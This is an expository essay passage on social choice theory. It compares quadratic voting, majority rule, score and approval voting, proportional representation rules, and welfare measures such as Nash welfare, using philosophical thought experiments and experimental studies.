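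The assumption about q is doubtful in a large election. If the result is worth $10,000 to someone and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, a vote is worth a cent. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, point out that whatever else brings people to the polls may also affect how many votes they buy. Someone who votes from duty might buy one vote on every issue, and someone who votes to express anger might spend all their credits on one. In both cases, the number of votes need not be proportional to what the voter stands to gain or lose.

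Surveys can also use quadratic voting. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) gave respondents a fixed budget to buy votes for and against a list of options, as an alternative to the rating scales that have dominated survey research since 1932. The budget makes respondents decide which issues matter most to them, whereas an ordinary scale lets them mark every issue as extremely important.

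### Votes bought with money

The original proposal for quadratic voting was to sell votes for money and share the proceeds equally among the citizens. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argued for using it in politics in *Voting Squared* (2015), where they disclosed that they had co-founded a company to commercialise it. The obvious objection is that the rich could buy more votes than the poor. A sharper form of the objection is that the case for it conflates different senses of "utility".

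In the derivation above, a voter weighs a stake, u, against a price, so both must be in the same unit. If the price is in dollars, u is the amount the voter would pay to get their way. Economists may call this utility because it correctly describes the voter's choices. But utilitarians want to add up welfare, and a dollar usually makes more difference to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. If two people would gain equally from a policy, the richer one will pay more for it and buy more votes.

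Suppose 60 poor voters want a subsidised bus service and 40 rich voters don't. The service would reduce each rich voter's welfare by 1 unit, and a dollar is worth four times as much to a poor voter as to a rich one. The table shows what happens as the poor voters' gain increases, listing the total for the service first.

| Gain per poor voter | Welfare at stake | Votes bought | Majority rule | Quadratic voting |
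|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 to 40 | 7.5 to 40 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 120 to 40 | 30 to 40 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | 240 to 40 | 60 to 40 | Right | Right |

On issues that divide rich from poor, either rule can be better by utilitarian standards. When rich and poor voters split the same way and feel equally strongly, the distortion affects both sides equally and quadratic voting produces the right result.

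A defender can reply that the rule is meant to be efficient rather than to maximise welfare. In the middle row, the rich would pay $40 in total to stop the bus service and the poor would pay only $30 to get it (taking a dollar as worth 1 unit of welfare to a rich voter). If the service were rejected and each rich voter then paid 90 cents, each poor voter could receive 60 cents, and everyone would prefer this to having the service. But the rule doesn't make the rich pay, and a second quadratic vote on whether they should would end in a tie, because the $36 transfer is worth exactly $36 to each side.

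Posner and Weyl also responded to worries about inequality by arguing that people don't know how rich they will be, so they would support redistribution as a form of insurance, and that quadratic voting is good at providing things that benefit everyone. This works if everyone faces similar risks, but then people would mostly agree and majority rule would do just as well. The argument does little for someone who is already poor and expects to stay poor.

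Charging richer people more for each vote would correct the bias, but the designer would have to decide how much a dollar is worth to people at each level of wealth. Even then, people who accept that the rich can buy more houses may object, for reasons unrelated to welfare, to letting them buy more say over the law.

The usual response now is to replace money with vote credits, which people can spend only on voting. *Impartiality and democracy* describes this shift among theorists. If everyone gets the same number of credits, wealth no longer buys influence, but people with higher stakes in every issue don't get more influence either. Someone with 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4 in two issues should buy 6 votes on one and 8 on the other, which uses 36 + 64 credits. Someone with stakes of 30 and 40 has the same budget and should also buy 6 and 8. Credits show which issues matter most to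 each voter but remove differences in overall intensity between voters, much as a theorist does by giving every voter the same total utility.

### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested both rules with equal budgets. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four measures then being prepared for the state ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Respondents also divided 100 points among the four measures by how important each was to them.

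Half the respondents then received one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or a single vote worth 2. These weights are close to those under exact quadratic voting with a budget of four credits (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2), but respondents didn't have to do the arithmetic.

Neither rule changed any of the results. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez redrew their respondents at random 10,000 times for each rule. They used the points as a measure of welfare and scaled it in the same way as VSE. These are the averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes:

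| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections where a minority won at least one issue | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare score under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Welfare score under majority rule, same voters | 71% | 94% |

Storable votes and quadratic voting both produced higher average welfare than majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. In simulations using the ballots respondents had actually cast, welfare fell in 28% of the elections that a minority won under storable votes and 36% of those a minority won under quadratic voting.

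Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, yet majority rule, which is the same in both columns, scored 71% with one group and 94% with the other. This 23-point gap is larger than the gain from either new rule. It comes mostly from the immigration measure, which was so close that small differences between the groups determined whether majority rule produced the right result. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the groups, majority rule scored 89%, storable votes 94% and quadratic voting 97%.

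The immigration measure also shows how hard it is to observe intensity. Among the respondents with a bonus vote, the measure's supporters gave it more points in total than its opponents did, but the opponents spent more bonus votes on it, 52 to 45. Casella and Sanchez note that only a few respondents account for the discrepancy and that it may be noise. In the quadratic group, 40% of people chose the single heavy vote, although their points implied that only 24% should have.

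The points are a weak measure of welfare. Respondents had no incentive to allocate them carefully, and because everyone had 100, someone whose family faced deportation could register no more total concern than someone mildly interested in school policy. The new rules also give people a fixed budget to divide among the same four issues, so some of their success comes from their similarity to the welfare measure.

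### Do different measures favour the same winner?

Even imperfect ratings can help test the proxy version of the utilitarian claim. In 2012 Hollande had the highest average rating on all the scales, but Baujard and colleagues say Bayrou was presumably the Condorcet winner. If so, a Condorcet method would have elected the wrong candidate by the utilitarian standard, but the loss would have been only 0.02 points per voter on the 0-to-2 scale.

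Results under different voting rules were more alike in the 2022 election. *2022 French Presidential Election* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2025) used a survey representative of the French electorate and a separate trial in polling stations. In both, the same candidate won under the official rule, approval voting, score voting and majority judgement, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. A theorist who cared about the median voter would therefore have chosen the same president as a utilitarian. In the survey, unlike in earlier trials, two of the alternative rules also ranked most of the other candidates in roughly their official order. But a handful of French presidential elections can't show how often the measures agree, and the candidates in all of them had campaigned to win under the official rule.

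Lebon, Baujard and colleagues have since published the survey's 1,972 responses in *Dataset Description*. About half the respondents filled in a score ballot from −1 to 4, and they were also asked for their sincere opinion of each candidate from 0 to 20. Researchers can therefore check whether people's ballots match their opinions, and whether the candidate with the highest total on the ballots also has the highest total in the opinion ratings.

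Ratings are much less useful for comparing the sum of utilities with measures that give priority to the badly off. In a large electorate, every serious candidate gets the lowest grade from at least one voter. In 2012 roughly a third of voters gave it even to Hollande. If the lowest grade is 0, every candidate ties at zero on both the utility of the worst-off voter and Nash welfare, which is the product of voters' utilities. To break the tie, a researcher would have to know which zeros came from people who would lose their livelihoods and which came from people who would merely be annoyed.

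## Thought experiments about minorities, shares and fair procedure

Philosophers have constructed thought experiments that stipulate how much each voter has at stake, and in which the option with the highest total utility seems wrong. Such a case matters for comparing voting rules only if something like it happens in elections and if taking it seriously would change which rules rank best.

### The utility monster

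The best-known case is the utility monster in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gets far more utility from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Suppose 99 ordinary voters have a utility of 2 under A and 1 under B, while the monster has 1 under A and 201 under B. B has the larger total, 300 to 199, but none of the usual voting rules would elect it, because the monster has only one ballot. These rules all score equally badly on VSE in this election, so one monster facing 99 united opponents doesn't change their ranking.

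Utility monsters scattered across the electorate could change which ranked rule is best. The distributions that Armstrong and Mattei tested include the Pareto distribution, in which a few utilities are very large. The chance that a utility exceeds x is 1/x^α, so a lower α means more extreme monsters. With three candidates, second place is worth (α − 1)/(3α − 1) of a point under the earlier formula for the best ranked rule.

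| α | Share of all utility in the top 1% of values | Second place, for the sum | Second place, for Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 0.04 | 0.33 |

As utility monsters become more extreme, the best rule for total welfare approaches plurality, because any voter might care enormously about their first choice. The best rule for Nash welfare in a large electorate doesn't change, since taking logarithms reduces the monsters' influence. So the objection could affect the choice of rule, but only in an electorate where a handful of people have most of the welfare at stake.

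Nobody seems to enjoy consumption the way Nozick's utility monster does, but people can differ greatly in how much they stand to lose. A refugee facing deportation could easily have a hundred times as much at stake as a neighbour who would like slightly lower taxes. Yet few people would find it repellent to give the refugee's interests a lot of weight. Nozick's case is repellent partly because the monster ends up far better off than everyone else.

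If we add the square roots of utilities, A now wins the monster election by 141 to 113. In the village school dispute, suppose everyone has a utility of 50 if the school stays open. Closing it would raise 10,000 taxpayers to 51 and lower 500 villagers to 10. The villagers' total loss is twice the taxpayers' total gain when we add utilities, and 2.8 times the gain when we add square roots. Someone who gives priority to the badly off can therefore reject the monster's claim and side even more firmly with the village.

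### A minority with more at stake

The ordinary version of the problem needs no monster. Let q be the minority's share of the electorate, and let s and t be the average stakes of minority and majority voters. The minority's side has the larger total when

qs > (1 − q)t, or s/t > (1 − q)/q

| Minority's share | Its average stake must be more than |
|---|---|
| 49% | 1.04 times the majority's |
| 40% | 1.5 times |
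| 33⅓% | 2 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 1% | 99 times |

A factor of 1.5 is realistic. Parents of young children probably care that much more than other people about a nursery closing, as do speakers of a minority language about the schools that teach it. Whenever the factor is large enough, majority rule chooses the worse option by the utilitarian standard, while a rule that collects honest reports of how much people care chooses the better one. Someone who thinks each person's interests should count equally, however strong they are, will say that majority rule was right, so here the objection does change which rule is best.

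A common reply is to cap how much one person can count, as score ballots do. On a scale from 0 to 5, a voter who uses the whole range has five times the influence of one who scores the two options one point apart. A minority smaller than one-sixth therefore can't defeat a majority whose members all mark at least one point of difference. In the school dispute, if taxpayers give closure 5 and keeping the school 4, and villagers give them 0 and 5, the school closes by 50,000 points to 42,500. On a scale from 0 to 20, the same attitudes would produce a tie at 200,000 points each, with taxpayers giving closure 20 and keeping the school 19.

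A cap on how much each person's interests count prevents the utility monster from prevailing, but it also prevents the village from prevailing. Most people want the first result, and many don't want the second. The cap applies equally to both cases because it doesn't depend on how well off each person is.

Quinn also had doubts about utilitarianism. He thought that reducing everything to a single dimension loses the structure that makes life interesting. He believed that any purely utilitarian ethics is vulnerable to some kind of monster, and that one monster is enough to refute the theory. He appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that nobody could exclude them all. That seems to go too far, since an upper limit on each person's utility excludes Nozick's monster by definition.

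When a reader suggested making each person's utilities add up to 1, Quinn replied that this was a bad rule, partly because people in a political dispute would never agree on how to measure the utilities. He preferred bounded utilities, though he thought these also failed in some cases and did nothing to stop voters from exaggerating. He still considered VSE important but not decisive in judging voting rules, a view close to the one-good version of the utilitarian claim.

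### Equal shares

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". His objection doesn't depend on unusual people. *Challenging Utilitarian Justice* (2019), a Georgetown University guide for students, explains that Rawls first grants that it is easy to see utilitarianism as the most rational conception of justice. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where the person who gains may not be the person who loses.

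Nozick also emphasised that people have separate lives, and inferred that "no one may be sacrificed for others". Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of his book, finds such suggestions sound but criticises Nozick for saying little about the foundations of the rights he relies on. Taken strictly, his principle also counts against rival measures of welfare such as Nash welfare and the sum of square roots, because both allow a large enough gain for some people to outweigh a loss for others. No voting rule can satisfy the strict principle, because someone loses whenever voters disagree. The principle is better suited to deciding what may go on the ballot, as a bill of rights does.

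Rawls's point about distribution applies more directly to voting rules. Suppose three voters can divide 300 units of money as 150, 150 and 0, or as 100 each.

| Measure | 150, 150, 0 | 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, if utility equals money | 300 | 300 |
| Sum, if utility is the square root of money | 24.5 | 30 |
| Nash (geometric mean), if utility equals money | 0 | 100 |
| Worst-off voter, if utility equals money | 0 | 100 |

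If an extra unit is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer equal shares. If utility is instead the square root of a person's share, equal shares give a clearly higher total, which is the standard utilitarian defence. A critic can reply by stipulating that the 150s and 100s are already utilities. The two divisions then have the same total, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, and Rawls objects to that indifference.

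The defence is also limited when the unequal division creates more wealth. If two voters would get more than 225 each and the third nothing, the sum of square roots is higher than with 100 each, but Nash welfare and the worst-off measure are lower. However, the worst-off measure, unlike Nash welfare, also ranks 100 each above a division that gives two voters 1,000 each and the third 99. That ranking is hard to defend to anyone except the third voter.

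Suppose the three voters vote on four options. Three options each leave out a different voter and give 150 to each of the other two, and the fourth gives everyone 100. Each unequal division beats equal shares by two votes to one, so equal shares are the Condorcet loser. They receive no first-choice votes, so neither plurality nor instant-runoff voting selects them. They also lose under the Borda count, where they get 3 points and each unequal division gets 5 if tied options split their points.

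Score and approval voting do better. If utility is the square root of money and voters scale their scores from 0 to 1, each voter gives equal shares about 0.82, for a total of 2.45, while each unequal division totals 2. If voters approve every option that gives them more than their average utility across the options, all three approve equal shares and only two approve each unequal division. Under STAR voting, equal shares get the highest score but then lose the runoff. In this election, a utilitarian who believes in diminishing returns and an egalitarian would both choose approval or score voting.

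Their agreement again ends at 225. If the unequal divisions give each of the two recipients more than that, score and approval voting select one of those divisions too. The egalitarian will then prefer veto, under which equal shares always win because nobody ranks them last. Approval voting is also vulnerable to conspiracy. If two voters approve only the division that favours them both, it wins by two votes to one.

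*Rawls and utilitarianism*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, describes Rawls's worry that a majority's combined gains could outweigh the rights of a few. This is a fair criticism of utilitarianism, but it applies even more to majority rule. A utilitarian sacrifices the minority only when the majority gains more in total than the minority loses, whereas majority rule can do so for any gain at all.

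### Filling ten seats

Suppose 100 voters elect a ten-seat legislature, with 60 supporting one party and 40 another. If voters get 1 unit of utility for each seat their party wins, giving all ten seats to the larger party produces a total of 600. A 6–4 split produces 360 for the larger party's supporters and 160 for the others, for a total of 520. Maximizing total utility therefore seems to require a legislature in which 40% of voters have no representative from their party.

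This conclusion assumes that a party's tenth seat is worth as much to its supporters as its first. Suppose instead that the nth seat is worth 1/n. Ten seats are then worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, to each supporter, while six are worth 2.45 and four are worth 2.08. The clean sweep now gives a total of about 176, while the 6–4 split gives about 230, the highest of any split.

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed choosing winners in this way in 1895, and theorists now call his rule Proportional Approval Voting. According to Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, these harmonic values are the only ones that give each party its proportional share, rounding aside, when every voter supports exactly one party. Other values give other results:

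| Value of a voter's nth favoured seat | Best split of ten seats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10–0 |
| 1/√n | 7–3 |
| 1/n | 6–4 |
| 1/2ⁿ | 5–5 |

Each of these results maximises a sum, so the minority is shut out by the assumption that each extra seat is worth the same to a voter, not by adding utilities. But this is a weak defence of the sum unless there is reason to think the harmonic values are correct. Thiele chose them because they produce proportional results, not because he had measured how voters feel about a seventh seat. A utilitarian who adopts them for the same reason can't then cite the sum as evidence for proportional representation.

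A better defence of proportional representation starts from the laws a legislature passes. In Jameson Quinn's 2020 essay, one possible test of a legislature is how closely its votes would match a referendum on the same proposals. Suppose a new law is backed by all 40 supporters of the smaller party and 18 of the 60 supporters of the larger one, and each party's legislators split in the same proportion as its voters. If the larger party holds all 10 seats, the law gets about 3 votes and fails, though 58% of the public wants it. If the seats are divided 6–4, it gets about 6 votes and passes. When everyone has the same amount at stake, the proportional legislature therefore produces more total utility, and the argument needs no assumption about the value of a seat.

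The advantage disappears when every vote follows party lines. The larger party can pass whatever it likes whether it holds six seats or all ten, and the smaller party can use its four seats to speak in debates but not to pass laws. Skowron (2018), in *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules*, notes that some critics of proportionality start from this kind of analysis of voting power inside the elected body.

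Quinn didn't think matching referendums was enough. By that test, one of the best methods is to draw legislators at random from the population. He also wanted representatives who are more capable than the average voter and whom voters can hold accountable. He instead proposed a score that multiplies the effectiveness of the average voter's ballot by the amount of choice that voter has.

### What proportionality costs

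Computer scientists have measured how much total utility is lost when a legislature is proportional. They usually count a voter's utility as the number of winners the voter approves, with no diminishing returns. Justified representation is a minimal standard of fairness for a legislature with k seats. It requires that if at least 1/k of the voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner.

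Suppose 1,000 voters elect 100 members. A bloc of 100 voters approves the same 100 candidates. The other 900 voters form 90 groups of ten, each approving a single candidate of its own. Electing the most approved candidates gives the bloc every seat, and the winners receive 10,000 approvals in total. Justified representation requires a seat for each small group, which leaves ten for the bloc and reduces the total to 1,900.

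The total falls by a factor of 5.3. In *The Price of Justified Representation*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) prove that this is close to the worst case, because the factor is never much more than √k/2 in a large legislature. They also prove that requiring justified representation never reduces the largest number of voters who can have at least one representative they approve. In simulations with three standard models of voters, legislatures that met the requirement could combine nearly the highest possible totals with broad representation.

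These figures shouldn't worry utilitarians much. The supposed loss comes from counting a bloc member's hundredth representative as much as the only representative anyone in a small group could have. With Thiele's values, the fair legislature scores about 1,193, and the one where the bloc wins every seat scores 519.

The loss of total approvals also depends on how much proportionality a designer wants. Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, compared rules on real and random ballots and found that Thiele's rule was the best compromise between the total number of approvals and the number of voters with a representative. Skowron then studied rules between Thiele's rule and simply electing the most approved candidates. With 100 seats, his formula guarantees at least 9% of the maximum approvals under Thiele's rule, and at least 17% if a voter's nth approved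 winner counts for 1/√n. He describes the resulting loss of proportionality as moderate, especially for reasonably large groups.

The trade-off can be harsher when some candidates are better than others. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) gives an example in which one way of extending justified representation achieves only about 1/k of the best possible welfare. Voters get representatives of their own, but those representatives are much worse. Diminishing returns help the utilitarian less here, because a voter may reasonably prefer a competent stranger to an incompetent ally.

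### The same losers every time

Single offices raise the same problem over time. If a town elects a mayor ten times and the same 60% of voters win every time, the totals are the same as in the ten-seat clean sweep. VSE scores each election separately, so it can't distinguish a town where everyone wins sometimes from one where the same people always lose.

Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, studies groups that make a series of decisions and must give sizeable minorities their way some of the time. Teh measures how much this lowers the total number of approvals, counting a minority's first success no more than the majority's hundredth. The simplest requirement is that any group that is large enough, and agrees often enough, gets its way at least once. When there are many more decisions than voters, this requirement hardly lowers the total, because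 a few concessions make little difference over a long series. Stronger requirements, under which a group's successes must grow with its size, can still lower the total substantially even over many decisions.

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of voters' utilities, leads to taking turns. Suppose the 60 voters' side holds office for a share x of the time and the 40 voters' side for the rest, and a voter's utility is the share of time their side is in power. The sum of utilities is largest when the majority always governs. Nash welfare is largest when x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 is largest, at x = 0.6, so the majority governs 60% of the time. The result resembles Thiele's because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows roughly like the logarithm of n, and maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product.

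A lottery can replace taking turns when there is only one decision. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), when only rankings are known and there are two options, the best possible worst-case ratio for Nash welfare is √2. The rule that achieves it would give an option favoured by 60% of voters about a 57% chance of winning. A country is unlikely to choose its president by lottery, but committees commonly rotate their chairs. Replacing the sum with Nash welfare changes the ranking of familiar rules and, in both cases, also supports sharing power between the sides. A rule that always gives the same winner for the same ballots cannot do this in a single election.

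### Fair welfare or fair power

Thiele's rival, the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, devised a rule that distributes the power to elect candidates, rather than welfare as Thiele's does. In one version, every voter earns imaginary money at the same rate, and a candidate wins a seat once their supporters can jointly pay a fixed price. The supporters' accounts then return to zero.

Peters and Skowron contrast Phragmén's and Thiele's rules with an example in which six voters fill 12 seats. Three allies approve the same three candidates, and each also approves a different fourth candidate. Each of the other three voters approves three candidates whom no one else approves. Phragmén's rule gives the allies, who are half the electorate, six seats and the other voters two each. Each ally then has four representatives, three of them shared. Thiele's rule gives the allies only their three shared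 candidates and the other voters three each, so everyone has three representatives.

Total welfare is 18 in both cases, so a plain sum gives no reason to prefer either. Welfare is more equal under Thiele's rule, but half the electorate controls only a quarter of the seats. The allies could object that they are being punished for agreeing with each other. The others could answer that the allies have no complaint, since everyone has the same number of representatives.

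Phragmén made a similar criticism in 1899. Suppose there are five seats, 3,000 voters approve the four candidates of one party, 1,000 approve the four candidates of another, and everyone approves an independent. Phragmén's rule elects the independent, three members of the larger party and one of the smaller. Thiele's rule also elects the independent but gives the larger party the other four seats, because it counts the independent as already representing the smaller party's voters. Phragmén thought this would discourage parties from agreeing on shared candidates.

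Peters and Skowron prove that the disagreement goes beyond Thiele's choice of values. A welfarist rule chooses winners using only the number of representatives each voter would get, and no such rule can always distribute power fairly by their standards. Replacing the sum with Nash welfare or the position of the worst-off voter therefore can't guarantee fair power either. According to *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2026), even an approximate version of one of these standards is impossible for any welfarist rule that never chooses one set of winners when another would make some voter better off and none worse off. But Thiele's rule does meet that standard when voters approve whole parties and a party can take any number of seats, so the conflict is milder in party-list elections.

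Sharing power fairly need not lead to a greater loss of welfare in the worst case. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) starts with a committee that voters can buy with equal budgets and fills any leftover seats with the most approved candidates. Under certain conditions, this method guarantees a share of the maximum approvals of order 1/√k, where k is the number of seats. Thiele's rule gives a guarantee of the same order.

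### Spite and other bad reasons

A sum of utilities can include pleasures that many people think should not count. Suppose 70 voters each gain 2 from electing A, only because A will humiliate a minority they dislike, and the 30 members of that minority each lose 4. The gains total 140 and the losses 120, so electing A raises total utility. Real candidates do campaign on such promises.

Harsanyi, who had argued for adding utilities, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. If we leave out the 140 units of spite, B is clearly the better winner.

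In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished preferences about one's own life from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people more or less weight than others because of what their neighbours think of them. This happens with kind preferences as well as spiteful ones. If non-swimmers support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count twice.

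Dworkin's line would exclude many ordinary votes, such as those for foreign aid, animal welfare and good schools for other people's children. Harsanyi's line excludes less and is more attractive, but a voter who wants harsher sentences may be moved by spite, by fear of crime or by both, and a ballot can't show which. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences* that public life does some of the filtering, because people who have to defend their choices to others tend to suppress their nastier reasons. If so, a secret ballot may filter less than an open debate.

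Excluding spite would change VSE figures, but it wouldn't obviously favour any particular rule. Suppose 60 voters would each gain 1 from a spiteful policy and 40 would each lose 2. Majority rule adopts the policy, while score voting with honest, unstretched scores rejects it. If instead 40 spiteful voters would each gain 2 and 60 others would each lose 1, score voting adopts the policy and majority rule blocks it. Which rule does better depends on whether spiteful people are usually in the majority and how strongly they feel, and simulations that draw utilities without modelling the reasons for them can't test this.

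Sen's criticism applies even to preferences that survive the filter. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), he rejected the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how much welfare each person has. One of his examples compares taxing a rich person to help a poor one with letting the poor person enjoy torturing the rich one. The utilities can be the same in both cases, yet most people think only the torture violates a right. Nash welfare and the worst-off measure can't distinguish the cases either, since they too depend only on the utilities.

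Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of welfare. Sen pointed out that people in lasting poverty or subjection often learn to want little, so small favours please them. Voters who have never had decent public services might rate a mediocre candidate highly and report losing little when a better one is defeated. In a related case, Nozick's experience machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to use it, which suggests they want more than satisfaction.

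If VSE measured contentment after the election, electing a candidate who could use drugs or propaganda to make everyone content would give a perfect score. Most simulations avoid this problem because they fix utilities before anyone votes. Low expectations are harder to correct for, at least in simulations that use survey ratings, and they would change the ranking of the voting rules if voters with low expectations mostly supported the same candidates.

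### An equal say

Some philosophers think the value of voting depends only partly on its results. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that giving everyone an equal say is a way to treat them publicly as equals, even though they disagree about justice and tend to see the world from their own point of view. Niko Kolodny argues in "Rule Over None" (2014) that the main point of democracy is to prevent some people from being the social superiors of others, which requires equal opportunity to influence political decisions.

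On these views, a benevolent planner who always chose the option with the largest sum of utilities would wrong people, even with a VSE of 100%. Giving villagers extra votes on their school or selling votes would also wrong people. But the objection gives much less reason to choose among the rules that reformers usually compare, because plurality, instant-runoff, Borda, approval, score and Condorcet methods all treat ballots alike, whoever casts them.

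A more demanding test of equal say is whether every ballot has an opposite that exactly cancels it. A Borda ballot and its reverse together give every candidate the same number of points. Two approval ballots cancel if one approves exactly the candidates the other rejects. Ballots also have opposites under score voting, STAR and the usual Condorcet methods. Plurality fails when there are three or more candidates, because no single vote can cancel a vote for A. Instant-runoff voting fails too, because the rankings ABC and CBA together give A and C one first-place vote each and B none. These two rules also had the lowest scores in Smith's simulations with honest voters. However, someone who understands equality as treating ballots alike has no reason to accept this test.

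Equality and welfare can also conflict. Drawing one ballot at random gives every voter the same chance of deciding the election, but in the German survey data this elected the best of three candidates only about half the time. If equal opportunity for influence were the only goal, this method would be hard to fault. Defenders of equal say presumably also want a rule that responds to how many people support each candidate, and they may want good results too.

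Instrumentalists think that only results matter. Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless using it leads to good outcomes. On his view, democracy is justified only if it works better than the alternatives. Equal votes may still be the best arrangement, since any authority that could give extra votes to people with more at stake could also abuse that power.

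Schultz-Bergin, in *Utilitarian Political Philosophy*, gives another instrumental reason to value procedure. He calls a procedure legitimate to the extent that people comply with its results for reasons other than fear of punishment. A utilitarian dictator might choose a policy worth 100 units of welfare but lose 30 to policing and fear. A democracy that chose a policy worth 85 and lost 5 to enforcement would produce more welfare, 80 units compared with 70. People also make plans that depend on others accepting election results, so Schultz-Bergin thinks voters have a reason to respect an outcome even when it isn't the best one. He allows that this reason can be outweighed and that people should sometimes disobey.

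This reply counts equality as valuable only where people care about it. If a population were happy to obey the dictator, Schultz-Bergin's argument would give no reason to object, while Kolodny would still object to one person ruling the rest. The reply also gives utilitarians a reason not to rely on VSE alone. A rule that elects slightly better winners could do more harm than good if many losing voters found its results baffling and refused to accept them. A theorist could subtract that harm from a rule's score, but would first need to know whether losing voters accept results more readily under some rules than others.

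## What people think groups should choose

Philosophers use thought experiments to ask readers what they think, but people who read philosophy are not a typical sample. Economists and psychologists have put similar questions to students, survey panels and members of parliament, whose answers sometimes had real consequences for other people.

### Vitamins, tastes and incomes

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked university applicants in Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people. Jones gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 from either fruit. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados produces the highest total, with 1,200 milligrams for Jones and 600 for Smith. If Jones gets only eight grapefruit and Smith gets everything else, each has 800. A large majority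 chose this equal division, although the total is 200 milligrams lower. When similar numbers instead described how much Jones and Smith liked the fruit, far fewer people chose the equal division and many more chose the highest total.

Elections affect both needs and tastes. The winner may decide whether some voters can get medical treatment and whether others have to look at a statue they dislike. A sum of utilities puts both on one scale, but these respondents apparently wanted to treat them differently.

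Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987) had small groups agree on a principle for distributing income before the members knew what they would earn. The groups mostly chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Suppose one policy gives three people incomes of 10, 50 and 90, and another gives them 20, 40 and 60. The first has the higher average, 50 compared with 40. A group that sets the minimum at 5 will choose the first policy, and a group that sets it at 15 will choose the second. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person will always choose the second.

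Maximizing total utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum is an attractive compromise between utilitarianism and Rawls, but it is hard to apply to voting. The minimum must mean the same thing for every voter, and lottery-based utilities don't provide such a level. An election also offers only a few candidates, so voters can't adjust the outcome until everyone is above the minimum, as a group dividing income can.

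### Choosing for five strangers

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, studied a task much closer to an election. They asked 405 Swiss students to choose one option for a group of five people after seeing how each member ranked the options. The members were online workers who earned $15 each for a single task, such as labelling images or filtering hate speech. Each option assigned the five tasks to the five workers differently. Students saw the options only as geometric symbols, so they couldn't overrule a worker's preferences because they thought them foolish. One student in four had a real group, but didn't know which of their choices would affect it.

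In the most revealing cases, a majority preferred one option, but another was a compromise that nobody ranked last. If a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0, the compromise scores higher when a second place is worth more than a certain fraction of a point.

| Majority's option | Compromise | Second place must be worth more than | Students who chose the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 first, 2 last | 2 first, 3 second | 1/3 | 86% |
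| 3 first, 1 second, 1 last | 2 first, 3 second | 1/2 | 63% |
| 3 first, 2 last | 5 second | 3/5 | 61% |
| 3 first, 1 second, 1 last | 1 first, 4 second | 2/3 | 39% |
| 4 first, 1 last | 5 second | 4/5 | 29% |

Most students chose the compromise sometimes, whereas a strict majoritarian would never choose it and someone who cared only about avoiding last places would always choose it. The typical student acted as if a second place were worth between 3/5 and 2/3 of a point, compared with 1/2 under the Borda count.

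The third and fifth rows of the table bear on whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large harms. In both, everyone ranks the compromise second, so choosing the majority's option instead gives some people their first choice and others their last. When three people would gain and two would lose, 61% of students kept the compromise, but 70% chose the majority's option when four would gain and one would lose. Most students therefore took account of how many people would gain or lose, while giving more weight to a drop from second choice to last than to a rise from second to first. But they didn't know how much better or worse off each change would leave people, and spending an hour or so on a disliked task is not a grave harm. People might well refuse the same trade if someone would lose their home.

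Ambuehl and Bernheim also compared each student's choices in 17 such cases with 22 possible rules. About 62% of students best fitted a scoring rule that gives second place more than half a point. The two most common rules were the Borda count and a near-veto rule, under which second place is worth at least 4/5 of a point. Fewer than 5% fitted the Condorcet rule and about 1% fitted plurality. Allowing for every possible way of handling majority cycles raised the share who fitted some Condorcet method to 10.6%. The best-fitting rules described the students' behaviour well, as the average student's departures from them were equivalent to choosing at random in 1.7 of the 17 cases.

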